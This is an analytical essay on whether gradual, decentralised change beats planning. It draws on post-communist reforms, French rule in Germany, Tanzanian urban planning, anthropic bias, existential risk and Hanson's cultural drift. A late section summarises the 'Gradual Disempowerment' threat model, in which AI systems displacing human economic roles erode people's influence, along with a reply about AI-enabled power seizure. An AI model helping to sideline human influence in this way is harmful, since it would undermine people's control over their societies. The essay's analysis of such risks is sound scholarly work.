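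The best evidence for fast reform comes from comparing former communist countries. Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) found in *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries* that countries that reformed early and extensively had grown more and become freer, and that most of the early leaders were still ahead. The Cato Institute, the free-market think tank that published the study, adds that rapid reformers suffered less social harm, as measured by a broad index of human development, and ended up with better institutions. Some gradualists had wanted to build courts and regulators before freeing markets, but no post-communist country tried that order, so nobody knows how it would have turned out.

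Most of the rapid reformers were in Central Europe and the Baltic, close to rich markets and with a good prospect of joining the European Union. These advantages may explain both why they reformed quickly and why they grew. Uzbekistan reformed very slowly and had the smallest fall in output of any former Soviet republic, but it also had cotton and gold to export and enough energy of its own, so its record doesn't prove that slow reform works better either.

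In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber shows that China came close to freeing prices suddenly. Its reformers argued about this throughout the 1980s, and in 1986 the government dropped a plan to change prices, taxes and wages together. In 1988 its leader, Deng Xiaoping, pushed for rapid price reform again. When the news became public, people emptied the shops and withdrew their savings, and the government retreated within weeks. Weber gives much of the credit for China's gradual path to economists who had studied the rural experiments, and to an old tradition in which the state steadied prices by buying and selling essential goods. If Weber is right, China's gradual reform was a deliberate policy that officials argued for and then enforced.

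### French rule in Germany

Burke expected the French Revolution to do harm far beyond France and long after his own time, and Hayek argued in 1960 that institutions have to evolve and cannot be designed. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) tested these claims in places that French armies occupied after 1792, where the French abolished guilds and feudal privileges and introduced a legal code that treated everyone as equal. An earlier version of the paper set Burke's warning against the reply of the radical writer Thomas Paine, who thought the old order was so entrenched that only a complete revolution could remove it.

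The occupation works as a rough natural experiment because the French chose territory mainly to protect their borders and spread their ideals. They were not looking for places that would grow. The economists compared 19 German territories. French rule lasted 19 years in two of them and three to six years in six others, and the remaining eleven never came under it. They measured prosperity by the share of people who lived in towns of more than 5,000. In the territories west of the river Elbe, which are the easiest to compare, these shares were:

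| Share living in towns | 1750 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territories under French rule | 8.1% | 15.0% | 43.6% |
| Other territories | 7.7% | 12.4% | 35.6% |

The economists then compared each territory with its own past and estimated that 19 years of French rule raised the share by about 12 percentage points by 1900. They found no benefit by 1850. They argue that the reforms mattered once industry arrived and people needed the freedom to start businesses and change jobs.

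Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reforms worked because they were so sweeping. After 1815 the old rulers returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and undid most of the changes. In the Rhineland, people who had gained from the reforms successfully fought to keep them. This complicates the case for reversible steps, because being able to undo a reform helps both a government that doesn't know whether it will work and nobles who know that it will work and that they will lose their privileges.

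Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that the 2011 study got many of its dates wrong. For example, it counts Westphalia's new legal order as ending in 1815 and returning only in 1900, although Prussia, which took over the territory, never restored the old legal privileges. They changed 31 of the 57 dates and dropped the abolition of serfdom, which had practically disappeared from much of Germany before the French arrived. In the original figures, by 1850 the average reform had been in force for 32 years in territories under French rule and 16 years in the other western ones. The corrected averages are about 33 and 28.5 years, which reduces the gap from 16 years to about 4.5.

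They also doubt that the occupations lasted long enough to change much, since about 64 per cent of people in the French-ruled territories (going by population in 1750) lived where French rule lasted six years or less. They attribute the growth of towns to coal instead. Two of the three territories that became major coal producers happened to be among those the French had ruled. When Acemoglu and colleagues left out the Ruhr, the best-known coal region, their estimate barely changed, but their sample still included the Rhineland, which also had coal.

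Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work*, recalculated the uncertainty in the original estimate with a method better suited to so few territories. For a territory under French rule for 19 years, the effect by 1900 could range from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 41. Edwards then used data on several hundred Prussian counties. Around 1800, about 9.7 per cent of people in western Prussia worked in manufacturing, compared with 3.6 per cent in the east, although the share living in towns was almost the same in both. Much of the west's industry was rural, so counting townspeople missed the west's early lead. Once Edwards allowed for differences between regions, counties that had been under French rule did no better in the late nineteenth century than other counties.

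A later study points the other way. Donges, Meier and Silva (2023) found in *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* that the German counties France had occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. The longest-occupied counties were mostly in or near the Rhineland, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for that region's earlier start.

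The French also redesigned their own country in 1790, replacing the old provinces with new departments. In some departments, the choice of capital was close to accidental. Chambru, Henry and Marx (2024), in *The Dynamic Consequences of State-Building*, found that people near the new capitals at first mainly got more taxation and law enforcement, but that in the long run the capitals gained more public services and grew faster. Some of that growth may have been drawn away from towns that weren't chosen, so we can't tell whether France as a whole gained.

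The German evidence does not show that imposed reform made people richer, but it doesn't support Burke or Hayek either, since Edwards' counties show no sign of lasting harm. It also doesn't compare design with evolution, because many territories that escaped French rule also reformed by decree. Between 1807 and 1811, for example, Prussian officials ended serfdom in law and opened most trades to anyone with a simple certificate. The best example of evolved change is the Rhineland before French rule, where feudal duties had largely become ordinary rents over several centuries.

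### Streets before houses in Tanzania

In the 1970s, while Nyerere's officials were moving farmers into villages, Tanzania began much more modest planning in its cities. Under a World Bank programme called Sites and Services, planners divided empty land into plots and provided roads and some basic services. Families then built their own houses.

*Planning ahead for better neighborhoods* (Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2021) compares land inside these projects in seven cities with nearby land that had also been empty but that nobody had laid out. Because the two kinds of land began in a similar state, later differences probably came from the planning. By the 2010s the planned areas had larger buildings, more regular layouts and better housing.

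Only half of the projects were on empty land. The others, as Michaels and colleagues describe, improved existing squatter settlements, a more gradual approach. According to *economics of greenfield urban planning*, the new areas ended up with better housing and higher land values than either the unplanned settlements next to them or the improved settlements, and were cost-effective in the long run. The comparison with the improved settlements is less reliable because they were already crowded when the work began.

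The layout had to come first because families could otherwise build over the footpaths. A family that builds on part of a footpath gains a room, while its neighbours lose only a little space. After enough families have done this, fire engines and water pipes can't get through, and making room for a road means knocking down houses. A planner can prevent this by marking out the road in advance, without knowing what kind of house anyone will want.

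The programme did less for the people it was meant to help. Henderson (2025) reports that the World Bank stopped funding such projects after critics complained that too little of the money was recovered and that poor people had not gained more secure rights to land. Many of the benefits went to middle-class residents. Some of the housing is therefore better because of who moved in, and the study does not show that the same families would have been worse off elsewhere. Even so, Tanzania began a similar scheme, called 20,000 Plots, in the late 1990s.

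### Who chose gradual reform?

How fast governments reformed depended partly on their circumstances. China's leaders could go slowly because their officials still obeyed them and collected the quotas. The Russian reformers took over in late 1991 with empty shops, almost no foreign currency and regions that were withholding taxes, so they could hardly have enforced a dual-track system even if they had wanted one. Comparing China with Russia therefore partly means comparing a working state with a collapsing one.

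Within the former Soviet bloc, the countries with the best prospects tended to reform fastest. Leaders of some slower reformers profited from delay, and Havrylyshyn and colleagues argue that this was often why those leaders preferred it. Gradual reform therefore compares well with Russia's experience but poorly with Poland's, and in both comparisons some of the difference existed before the reforms began.

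People also remember gradual reforms selectively. Hungary began to loosen its central plan in 1968 and Gorbachev loosened the Soviet one in the 1980s, but neither reform saved the system it was meant to repair. Discussions of gradualism that begin with China in 1978 and Russia in 1992 leave both out. A fair count would include them, along with rapid reforms that governments abandoned before anyone could judge their results.

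Russia's rapid reform may belong in that last group. ASEEES's *What Have We Learned, and Not Learned, from a Quarter-Century of Transition* says that Russia's "big bang" did not last long. By the middle of 1992 the central bank was again lending cheaply to state firms, and the government held the domestic price of oil so far below the world price that anyone with an export licence could make a fortune. Economists can therefore disagree about whether Russia's failures in the 1990s came from rapid reform or from the government abandoning it.

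China is just as hard to label. A single party directed the reforms and continued to issue five-year plans, but ASEEES also notes that regions with their own programmes did better, and that Beijing often adopted what they had worked out. Judging each case separately on each of the four contrasts reduces this difficulty.

| Case | Steps | Pace | Who decided | Response to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
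| Chinese farming | Small | Fast | Villages, then the government | Others copied what worked |
| Chinese prices | Small | Slow | The government | It retreated in 1988 |
| Russian prices | Large | Fast | A few ministers, then every seller | The government partly backtracked |
| French-ruled Germany | Large | Fast | The occupiers | Old rulers undid much of it after 1815 |
| Tanzanian plots | Large for streets, small for houses | Slow to fill up | Planners for streets, families for houses | Families could alter houses but not streets |

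### How well the track-record claim holds up

This evidence does not support the general claim that gradual, decentralised adjustment has produced better results than plans, though it supports some parts of that claim better than others.

Small steps did well where each part of the system could work on its own. One village could divide its fields without waiting for the next, and a mine could sell extra coal without upsetting its old customers. Small steps did badly where the parts had to fit together, as with streets in Tanzania, or where nobody enforced the old rules during the change, as in the Soviet Union. Poland took a very large step and recovered within a few years, so large steps are not always disastrous.

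The evidence that slow change is better than fast change is weak. Household farming, the most successful part of China's reforms, spread to almost the whole countryside in about five years. The former communist countries that moved fastest mostly did well, though they also had other advantages. One argument for patience is that a single reform usually achieves little. *Reform* (McMillan and Havrylyshyn, 2004), a debate in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, includes a study of 211 privatised firms whose investment as a share of sales rose by an average of 5 percentage points. A gain of that size is worth having but rarely justifies a crisis. However, a country that delays the reform for twenty years misses the gain in each of those years.

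The evidence is much stronger for letting many people decide, at least about farming, trade and building. Sachs, Roland and Weber disagree about how a country should leave central planning, but none of them thinks China should have kept its communes. In each success, however, an authority also did something that individuals could not do separately. The Chinese state enforced the quotas that protected factories from sudden losses, and Tanzanian planners kept the roads clear. Decentralised decisions worked well within enforced rules, but this does not show that decentralised change does better than planned change.

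The historical evidence best supports the claim that people should be able to respond to results. China's leaders let household farming spread because harvests rose, and gave up rapid price reform when the public panicked. Twenty years before Xiaogang, the same party had kept collecting grain under fixed quotas while millions starved. The country was under the same party's central control in both periods, so having a single authority cannot explain the difference. But these are a few well-known episodes, and nobody has counted how often governments received bad news and ignored it.

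## Does a good past record tell us anything about the far future?

The evidence so far does not show that gradual change does better than planning. Even if it did, anyone who used that record to defend a strange future would still need a reason to expect the same result thousands of years from now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this inference in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He used the term "Panglossian", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the view that evolution has a long record of success and will therefore keep leading somewhere good. That record includes cultural and technological change as well as biology, from single cells to minds and language, and then to the longer lives and better institutions of recent centuries.

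Bostrom rejected the Panglossian view because past progress may have been luck, and even if it wasn't, whatever caused it may stop working.

### What survivors can see

To show how luck could look like a trend, Bostrom imagined that life appears on a vast number of planets and dies out on 99.9999 per cent of them before it produces anyone who can think about history. Historians on the remaining planets would all see an unbroken record of success. People on Earth would therefore see much the same past whether success had been almost certain or extremely unlikely.

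Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the size of this effect in a simple model in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If a catastrophe happens with probability P, and a civilisation survives it with probability Q, then the share of surviving civilisations that find one in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the catastrophe happens in half of all histories and one in ten of the civilisations that face it survive. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 never face it and 5 face it and survive, so only 5 of the 55 survivors, about 9 per cent, have it in their records. If they took 9 per cent as the true rate, they would underestimate the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of 5.5.

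The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias estimates of risk in the way people suppose. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is evidence of safety. If a civilisation is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long, finding that it has lasted makes the safer possibility nine times as probable as the other. This reply does not apply to Bostrom's example, which assumes so many planets that somebody was bound to survive somewhere. Philosophers still disagree about what a survivor in that position should conclude.

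The long record is informative about natural disasters. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) reasoned that *Homo sapiens* would probably not have lasted 200,000 years if the yearly chance of natural extinction were high. They put that chance almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and found that survivorship bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the record, was unlikely to change the result much. The record is less informative about engineered diseases, which have existed for only a few decades, than about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people for the whole 200,000 years. Survivorship bias also matters less when comparing countries, because societies that collapse leave ruins and neighbours who write about them.

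### When competition stops rewarding what people value

Bostrom's other objection is that the good record may not continue, even if it was not luck. Competition may have produced minds, play and affection because these traits helped creatures survive and reproduce, but the traits may not always help.

Nick Bostrom imagined a future of uploaded minds, much like Hanson's ems, who can buy mental skills as separate modules. An upload who is mediocre at arithmetic stops doing it and rents the best arithmetic module on the market. Later it does the same with planning, language and memory, because uploads who keep doing these things themselves fall behind. In the end, the economy may consist of specialised modules that trade with each other. It would still be intricate and productive, but no one conscious would be left to benefit from it.

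In a second, milder scenario, everyone stays conscious but has no time for anything except work. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship among the things that make life worth living, and asks why anyone should expect them to stay useful. They may have spread partly as displays, since someone who can spare the effort to be funny or dance well is probably healthy and clever. Minds that can inspect each other directly may be able to learn this with less effort.

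Bostrom does not estimate how likely either scenario is, so the two scenarios show only that competition could destroy what people value while continuing to produce complexity. Milder examples already exist, such as lame chickens on industrial farms and early farming techniques that fed more people without making most of them better off. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only worldwide coordination could prevent such outcomes.

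### Judging the past by values the past produced

Calling the past a success is somewhat circular, because people today learned what to approve of from parents, schools and laws that the last few centuries produced. If those centuries had gone differently, people would probably have learned to approve of something else, and would still think the past had gone well.

Modern people may be especially prone to this mistake. In *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*, Hanson complains that they give custom and ritual far less weight than their ancestors did when judging morality, and tend to treat conscience as direct evidence. If conscience mostly reflects what a person's surroundings taught them, its approval of those surroundings is weak evidence that they are good.

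The best reply is to judge each change by standards that people held before it happened. Parents in 1700 wanted their children to live, and peasants wanted enough to eat. The fall in child deaths since 1800 is therefore a success by the standards of people who lived before it.

But this reply defends only part of the record. Many of the same parents would have been horrified by the decline of religion and by equal rights for women, so these changes count as progress only by later standards. A defender can say that people changed their minds about slavery or women's rights for good reasons, but must then defend those reasons without appealing to how many people now accept them. Verdoux (2009) argues in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that historical progress is an illusion, which is more plausible for history as a whole than for child deaths, where it is hard to believe.

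The reply also applies to the future. If the wishes of people in 1700 are a fair test of what came afterwards, the wishes of people today are a fair test of the next few centuries. The em world would do well on hunger and illness, but some ems would live only for an afternoon, and people who think a life should last longer would judge it badly.

### Errors that end the process

People can learn by trial and error only if someone survives the error. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people cannot handle such risks by waiting to see what happens and then fixing the damage.

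The philosopher Toby Ord developed this argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with natural causes contributing only about one in 10,000. He presents these figures as his own rough judgements. If they are right, almost all of the danger comes from things people have only recently become able to do, and we can learn little about it from the long record of survival.

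Besides extinction, Ord's definition includes humanity becoming stuck in a world that nobody wants, because market competition, population growth or natural selection keeps pushing everyone towards it and no one can organise a way out. Small steps could produce such a lock-in as easily as a single disaster.

Even a perfect record supports only a limited forecast. Suppose every new technology has the same chance of destroying civilisation, and nobody has any idea beforehand what that chance is. After n safe technologies, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next m will all be safe as

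(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 safe technologies, the next one is 99.9 per cent likely to be safe. But the next 1,000 are only about 50 per cent likely to all be safe, and the next 10,000 only about 9 per cent. On these assumptions, a clean record justifies some confidence about a period much shorter than the record, but not about one much longer. In reality, the risk from each new technology may rise as technologies become more powerful, or fall as people learn to handle them.

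When people can't risk an error, they have to rely on theory, which can also fail. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Ord describes both calculations as a warning about how much anyone should rely on such predictions.

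Avoiding risky trials can also do harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, quoted in Reason's *The Luddites' Veto*, argued in 1988 that people who demand trials without errors will try fewer things, and so miss chances to reduce the dangers they already live with. A society that had banned vaccination until someone proved it harmless would have kept smallpox. His argument is persuasive for vaccines because a bad vaccine harms some people and the rest stop using it. It is much weaker for a trial that could kill everyone, because no later improvement can make up for that.

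### When change outruns reaction

If change speeds up, people have less time to notice mistakes. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled estimates of world output over two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, at about a hundred times the rate of the period before. He bases his forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks on this pattern, and in his blog post *Flexible Law Wins* he expects such an economy within a century or so. Cutting the doubling time from the present fifteen years or so to three weeks would make growth about 260 times faster.

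The past transitions are a small sample, and Hanson himself wrote in 1998 that they only weakly suggest another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

In *The future of growth*, Vinding expects growth to slow towards zero, partly because of physical limits. An economy that doubled every fifteen years for ten thousand years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such limits rule out permanent rapid growth, but they allow a burst lasting years or decades. People might make many irreversible decisions during that burst and live with them for a very long time.

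The danger of rapid change depends on how quickly people can react. If a harmful activity doubles every T years, and people take τ years to notice it and respond, the activity grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) in the meantime. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, thirteen years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Over thirteen years, an activity that doubles every 20 years grows about 1.6-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows about 90-fold. An activity growing fifty times as fast as the first would double about every five months and grow about 6 billion-fold, though more realistically it would run out of some resource first.

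Faster reactions could cancel the effect, because only the ratio of τ to T matters. Fast-thinking ems might detect a problem and agree on a treaty within days. But the Adam Smith Institute's *Genes, Guesses and Going Concerns* points out that although AI can speed up the guessing in science, experiments still take time. A CFC molecule takes years to reach the ozone layer, however fast anyone thinks. Human institutions are slow too, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can improve some of them only before very rapid change begins.

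Values may also change faster. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, observed that human values have changed faster when human capacities did. As change speeds up, people will live to see more of it, and will live alongside younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

### Hanson's doubts about cultural evolution

Hanson has become much less confident that cultures correct their own mistakes. The problem, which he calls cultural drift, is that cultures change for reasons unrelated to whether the changes help them survive and spread. He told the blogger Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that he wrote *The Age of Em* without thinking about drift and now expects a long delay before brain emulations and starships.

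His argument depends on the scale at which people can try something different. One shop can change its opening hours and learn from the result, but a couple who reject their society's norms about marriage or child-rearing face disapproval from everyone around them, so such norms mostly change across a whole society at once. Payment for organs is an extreme case, since only Iran allows it and people have almost no alternative to learn from. Shops compete within a culture, but widely shared norms can improve through competition only if cultures compete with each other.

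Hanson thinks this competition has almost stopped. He contrasts the present with the world of a few centuries ago in Hanson (2026), *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, and the interview.

| | A few centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few world cultures |
| Selection | Frequent war, disease and famine | Rich, peaceful cultures that almost never die |
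| Surroundings | Economy doubled in about 1,000 years | Economy doubles in about 20 years |
| Attitude to norms | Most people tried to keep them | People admire those who change them |

A village that adopted a harmful custom in 1700 might starve or lose its land to neighbours, but other villages would carry on. If a world culture adopts a harmful custom, the harm may go unnoticed for generations, and few other cultures would be left for it to copy. Hanson compares the situation to driving faster along a road that bends more sharply, with a worse view and looser steering.

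His evidence that competition between cultures matters comes mostly from species and firms. He told Ivan that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as reefs, rainforests and rivers, which hold many small species, than from large uniform ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than industries with a few big ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. Managers usually fail to repair a broken company culture, even though they can dismiss almost anyone and could make a fortune by succeeding.

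These comparisons make the argument plausible but don't establish it. Reefs and rainforests differ from other habitats in many ways besides fragmentation, and nobody has a sample of world cultures to compare. When Ivan asked how large the effect was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers.

His most direct evidence is the fall in birth rates. He blames widely shared norms, such as longer education, later marriage and more demanding parenting, and expects world population to begin falling in about thirty years. He thinks innovation will then nearly stop, and that fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) may eventually replace the present civilisation, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles every twenty years. At that rate there would be about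 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three.

In September 2026, Hanson decided that less variety, weaker selection and faster-changing surroundings were not enough to explain how quickly cultures were getting worse (Hanson 2026, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*). He now mainly blames artists, philosophers and political activists, who he says saw engineers and merchants gain prestige from innovation and began to innovate with morals. An engineer soon learns whether a bridge stands up, but someone who reforms marriage may wait a century for results. Hanson thinks people should innovate only as fast as feedback arrives, changing their methods readily and their goals much more slowly.

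Hanson is slightly more hopeful in a later post, *Cultural Scope*. He notes that modern cultures leave technology and business largely free to vary, whereas a peasant's culture fixed most details of daily work. World culture therefore controls fewer things, so drift is probably less severe than it would otherwise be.

### What the critics answer

Hanson's interviewer most doubts the forecast's link between population and innovation, which relies on models such as one by the economist Charles Jones. If new ideas come in proportion to the number of people, and population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, then all future generations together supply only about 100 times this year's effort, so knowledge approaches a ceiling. Ivan, in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, points out that Jones said his results were not a forecast, and that past innovation depended heavily on a few unusual places,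 such as Britain before the Industrial Revolution.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, also doubt that a smaller population would do so much harm. In an interview Ivan quotes, Boyd says innovation now depends less on population size because specialised institutions produce it, and Richerson adds that formal education exposes each student to far more technical knowledge. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts, though, that cheap human-level AI could keep growth going if it arrived early enough. The date of the decline is also uncertain, and the United Nations projections Ivan cites put the peak of world population around 2080.

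The Amish forecast also has weaknesses. Ivan suggested that religious groups might go on supplying recruits to a less fertile mainstream, as the countryside did for European cities during the centuries when they had more deaths than births. Hanson answered that this works only while the mainstream is large and attractive. High birth rates may not last. Bostrom (2009) cites a 1985 figure of nine children for the average Hutterite woman, but Katherine White (2002) documented a steep fall in Hutterite fertility in the later twentieth century.

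Other critics dispute that cultures have become nearly the same. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, compared folklore, music, and variation in norms and values, and found that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse, despite pressure to converge. Hanson would discount folklore and music, because they rarely affect how many children people have or whether a society survives. The differences in norms and values are harder for him to dismiss, though they don't show how much variety the world has lost.

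Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, agrees that variety is disappearing but gives nearly the opposite explanation. Tan argues that modern competition selects too strongly, and for the wrong things. Universities that compete on publication counts, for example, come to resemble each other and lose the seemingly inefficient habits that help them adapt. The article is a perspective and does not test this explanation. But if Tan is right, Hanson's proposals to let markets govern more of life could make the loss of variety worse.

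Feedback sometimes corrects norms. A commenter on Hanson's September post listed three practices that people gave up after seeing the harm: wet nursing, factory work by children, and courts routinely giving mothers full custody after divorce. Most of these harms appeared within one childhood, so the examples fit Hanson's rule quite well. They don't show how people would detect a harm that takes two hundred years to appear.

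Hanson's measure of success raises a further difficulty. In the centuries when, by his account, cultural evolution worked well, most people were poor and lost a large share of their children. Clear gains in welfare came after the conditions he praises began to disappear. He can reply that these gains came from technology and business, where trial and error still worked. Even so, "adaptive" means only that a culture lasts and spreads. He worries about changes in norms, including those on slavery and the beating of children, and many people would accept a somewhat less adaptive culture to keep the new norms.

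Ivan noticed a related puzzle. Hanson wants to protect cherished parts of modern culture, such as open inquiry, from natural selection, but by his own account modern culture is in trouble because it stopped following selection. Hanson's answer is to choose a few of these parts and combine them with whatever helps a culture last. In *The End Of Culture*, he now hopes to replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering, and *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026) suggests that this might be better than reviving blind evolution. He has therefore given up the premise that the good record of unguided cultural change carries over to the future.

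### Losing influence in small steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another way conditions could change. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power or any single step looking like a disaster.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

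A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, because a general strike could ruin it within months. If companies that run on AI later pay 95 per cent of the taxes, the government could ignore the same strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers often depend little on their citizens.

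The losses may reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them, and AI-made media can make those rules seem normal. This can happen without force, through ordinary business decisions. A manager might replace a team with cheaper software, and a competitor that doesn't do the same may go bankrupt.

This threatens the best-supported part of the case for gradual change, that people should be able to respond to results. Chinese leaders gave up rapid price reform in 1988 because the public's panic threatened the economy they governed. In the world Kulveit and colleagues fear, people could still see what was going wrong and complain, but anyone could ignore them without losing much.

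Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended, because people could then ask their own systems to warn them and act for them. He worried more about a small group using AI to take power, which would call for different precautions. Kulveit and colleagues think that obedient systems would not be enough, because a system that does what a company wants will help it compete, even where competition harms people in general.

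Much of the dispute is about ownership. If people own the companies that AI systems run, they may keep their influence after their labour has lost its value. Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that they probably would not, because owners who depend on others to understand and manage their wealth tend to lose control of it, as many aristocrats did when commerce and industry grew. But aristocrats didn't have advisers who were both cleverer than their rivals and reliably loyal, and nobody knows whether AI systems will be both.

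Hanson sees some promise in the same prospect. In *The End Of Culture*, he points out that people let capitalism run most of the AI world, and suggests that cultural drift might end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy. Competition would again remove practices that did not work, but most of the competitors would be AIs.

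## If every step is acceptable, is the destination acceptable?

Someone who doubts that a good record predicts the far future can still defend gradual change by arguing that if each generation accepts the change it makes, nobody has to forecast where the changes lead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested something close to this in a conversation with Hanson, which he posted as *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. According to the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Aaronson thinks people are comfortable with each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if the changes eventually produce a very different future. Aaronson worries much more about a sudden replacement, like an alien invasion, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

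### What 1 per cent a generation adds up to

If each generation keeps 99 per cent of what it inherits, and nothing lost comes back, the share left after n generations is 0.99ⁿ. Half remains after about 69 generations, and a tenth after about 229.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. Hanson told Aaronson that AI would also change continuously, with each version fairly similar to the one before, so a "generation" could be much shorter than a human one.

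| Time between generations | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | about 1,700 years | about 5,700 years |
| 1 year | 69 years | 229 years |
| 1 month | under 6 years | about 19 years |

At the human pace, people today would share half their values with the late Roman Empire and a tenth with the builders of the first cities. At the monthly pace, nine-tenths of the original values could disappear before a child left school or soon after.

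Assuming that lost values never return may overstate the loss. Suppose a culture's values are its answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each generation reverses 1 per cent of the answers at random. Some reversals undo earlier ones, so after 69 generations the culture still agrees with its ancestors on about 62 per cent of the questions. After 229 generations it agrees on about 50 per cent, the same as would be expected of two lists filled in at random.

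A core of values might also never change. If 30 per cent of values were fixed and the rest changed by 1 per cent a generation, 37 per cent of the original values would remain after 229 generations. The AI researcher Katja Grace proposed such a core to Hanson in another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, and gave the experience of happiness as an example. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now.

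Hanson also raised a problem with measuring what has been lost. A person who loves a particular song may not mind if it disappears, as long as people still enjoy hip hop. They may not mind if hip hop disappears as long as people still enjoy music, or if music disappears as long as people do something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson said he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. The same future could therefore count as keeping almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how broadly someone describes what they value.

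### The self-torturer

The arithmetic shows that small steps can lead a long way, which is no objection if they lead somewhere good. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a case in which they clearly don't. A man wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can never turn it down, but each week he can either leave it alone or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000.

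The settings are so close together that he cannot feel the difference between one and the next, so taking the money seems sensible every time. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. He knows where he is heading, because at the start of each week he can briefly try other settings before the dial returns to its place.

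Almost everyone thinks the man should take some of the money and stop well before 1,000. Philosophers disagree about which part of his reasoning is wrong.

A simple answer is that some of the steps were bad. If the pain at 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, and the harms of the separate steps add up to the total harm, then the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm. On this view, the man wrongly assumes that a difference he can't feel doesn't matter. A generation could make the same mistake by giving up something so small that it doesn't notice the loss.

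Quinn thought the man's preferences were reasonable. The man prefers every setting to the one below it, but also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are not transitive, meaning they don't carry over from neighbouring settings to distant ones. Quinn advised choosing a stopping point at the start and keeping to it unless new facts come to light. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a man who never made a plan and drifted to 1,000 would have broken no plan but still made a serious mistake.

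In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the man to someone whose project has no definite point of completion. A person who wants to write a good book must spend many afternoons typing, but no particular afternoon is essential. Someone who takes every afternoon off won't write the book, although no single afternoon off was the mistake. Likewise, the man fails to live a fairly comfortable life although no single turn of the dial ruins it. He is wrong to assume that a bad series of choices must contain a bad choice. If they are right, people could examine every step carefully, find none to reject, and still end up somewhere terrible.

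Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that they have not distinguished the case from the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains will eventually have no heap. Most philosophers respond by rejecting the premise that removing one grain never makes a difference, even though nobody can say which grain does. If Elson is right, the man should likewise reject the general rule that one more setting is always fine.

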